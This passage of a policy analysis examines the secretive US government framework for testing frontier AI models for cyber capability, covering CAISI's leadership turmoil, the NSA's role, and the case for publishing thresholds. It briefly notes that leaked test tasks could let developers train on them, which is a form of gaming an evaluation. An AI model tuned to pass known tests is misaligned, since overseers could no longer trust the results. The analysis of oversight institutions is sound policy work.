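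Semafor also expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, a participating company probably hands over a model with its filters off, much as it did for CAISI. Reuters reported that CAISI has a role in the new framework, but neither Reuters nor the White House has described how it divides the work with the NSA. The White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

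There is no public list of participants. OpenAI and Anthropic very likely take part, given that the White House asked in September for US agencies to test their models before AISI did. Attending a briefing is weaker evidence of participation, since a company may want to read the terms before it decides.

Developers that were not at the briefing must decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories complained about this, and that critics told her officials might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A small company that did not know its model had crossed the threshold would miss the chance to have the government look for dangers, and perhaps the early access to partners that comes with it.

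Attempts to get the documents released have failed so far. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Who is in charge of CAISSI

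CAISI has had no permanent head for much of 2026. In April the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his appointment. Some officials told the Journal that the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, was director when CAISI announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

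The White House also gained more direct control of the centre. Around April, Lutnick invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary of a story in The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may be part of the same change.

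Closer ties could help the centre if they bring the money it needs. Its $10 million a year would pay for less than 20 days of the search for misbehaviour that OpenAI described to the Australian inquiry. Some tests cost far less to run, such as AISI's successful runs on its Zero Energy network, which used only a few hundred dollars of computing each. But designing that network took five months, and CAISI has been losing staff. Testing agents also takes more expert attention than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a test which only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

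Some critics fear that CAISI results might be altered to please a company or the president. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing such a change, because one of the White House officials who now supervise the centre was reportedly among those who stopped its reports.

Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The force will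 also review how the government learns about AI-related breaches and other incidents.

None of this gives the force authority over CAISSI, whose officials answer to Cairncross and Kratsios. Neither is among the force's announced leaders. Trump's announcement set out no powers for the force, and he has not given it a role in enforcing the companies' White House accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The force could still recommend changing who tests models. For now, a developer looking for the federal body responsible for model safety would find CAISSI, the NSA, two White House offices and a new task force, with no public account of who settles disagreements between them.

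### Is the NSA the right judge?

The strongest argument for the NSA as a tester is its expertise. An agency that breaks into foreign networks knows which hacking skills are rare, and it can test models on techniques that criminals have not yet discovered. CAISI and a private evaluator can build realistic networks, as AISI does, but they may not know when a model has found a technique that only a few governments could use. The NSA's expertise also answers Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn, who asked the Associated Press what government testing is for when companies also hire their own evaluators.

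The Federation of American Scientists objects that no one can correct the NSA. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model would count as ordinary and its developer would have no reason to offer early access. If it set the threshold too low, companies would spend weeks on reviews of harmless models, and some would probably stop volunteering. A test built from tasks that interest the NSA could also miss simple attacks on hospitals or small firms. The officials the director must consult all belong to the executive branch and have no formal power to overrule the decision.

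The agency's interest in using these models makes the problem worse. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued three days after the order, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. A low threshold would give the NSA early access to more models. The voluntary framework somewhat limits the temptation to set a low one, because a company can leave if it finds the demands excessive.

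The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure facilities and staff, already work with the agencies involved, and do not depend on AI companies for money. They would check the standards and the tests, and government officials would still make the final decision. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, but they would do less about the conflict of interest, because the centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would be easy and would reveal nothing about the tests.

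### How much needs to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. They may contain unpatched vulnerabilities or reveal the NSA's methods, and if they leaked, developers could train on them. Even AISI, which publishes much more, benefits from keeping some of its tests private.

Hiding the threshold is harder to defend. Because the review is voluntary, a developer can avoid it by declining, so officials need not fear that it would hold its model just below the threshold. A foreign spy could use the results to decide which model to steal, but developers already advertise their models' hacking ability, as OpenAI did when it placed Astra in its highest cyber category.

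If the designations were published, outsiders could compare the lists of covered and uncovered models with AISI's scores and work out roughly where the threshold lies. Experts could also use the comparison to notice a threshold in the wrong place, for instance if a model that completed AISI's hardest network was not covered. That seems more important than keeping the threshold's approximate position secret.

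The government has the least reason to keep the procedure secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not learn which companies are covered, what criteria the government uses or who the trusted partners are. Cato is usually sceptical of regulation, so its objection is not simply a demand for stricter rules. The government could publish the unclassified framework, the names of willing participants and the number of days it spent on each model without disclosing any test questions.

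Confidentiality has one advantage for safety, because a company may show more to officials who will not publicise its mistakes. The order also requires the government to protect companies' trade secrets. However, AISI publishes damaging findings about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and still gets new ones to test, so companies will evidently tolerate some publicity. They might be less willing to work with the NSA, whose staff may use what they learn for hacking.

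Classified test results can still protect people who never see them. If the NSA found that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, for example, CISA could warn hospitals and the developer could strengthen its filters. The order creates a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws, although the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it by July. But when an American developer announces that its model went through government testing, customers cannot learn from the framework whether the model passed.
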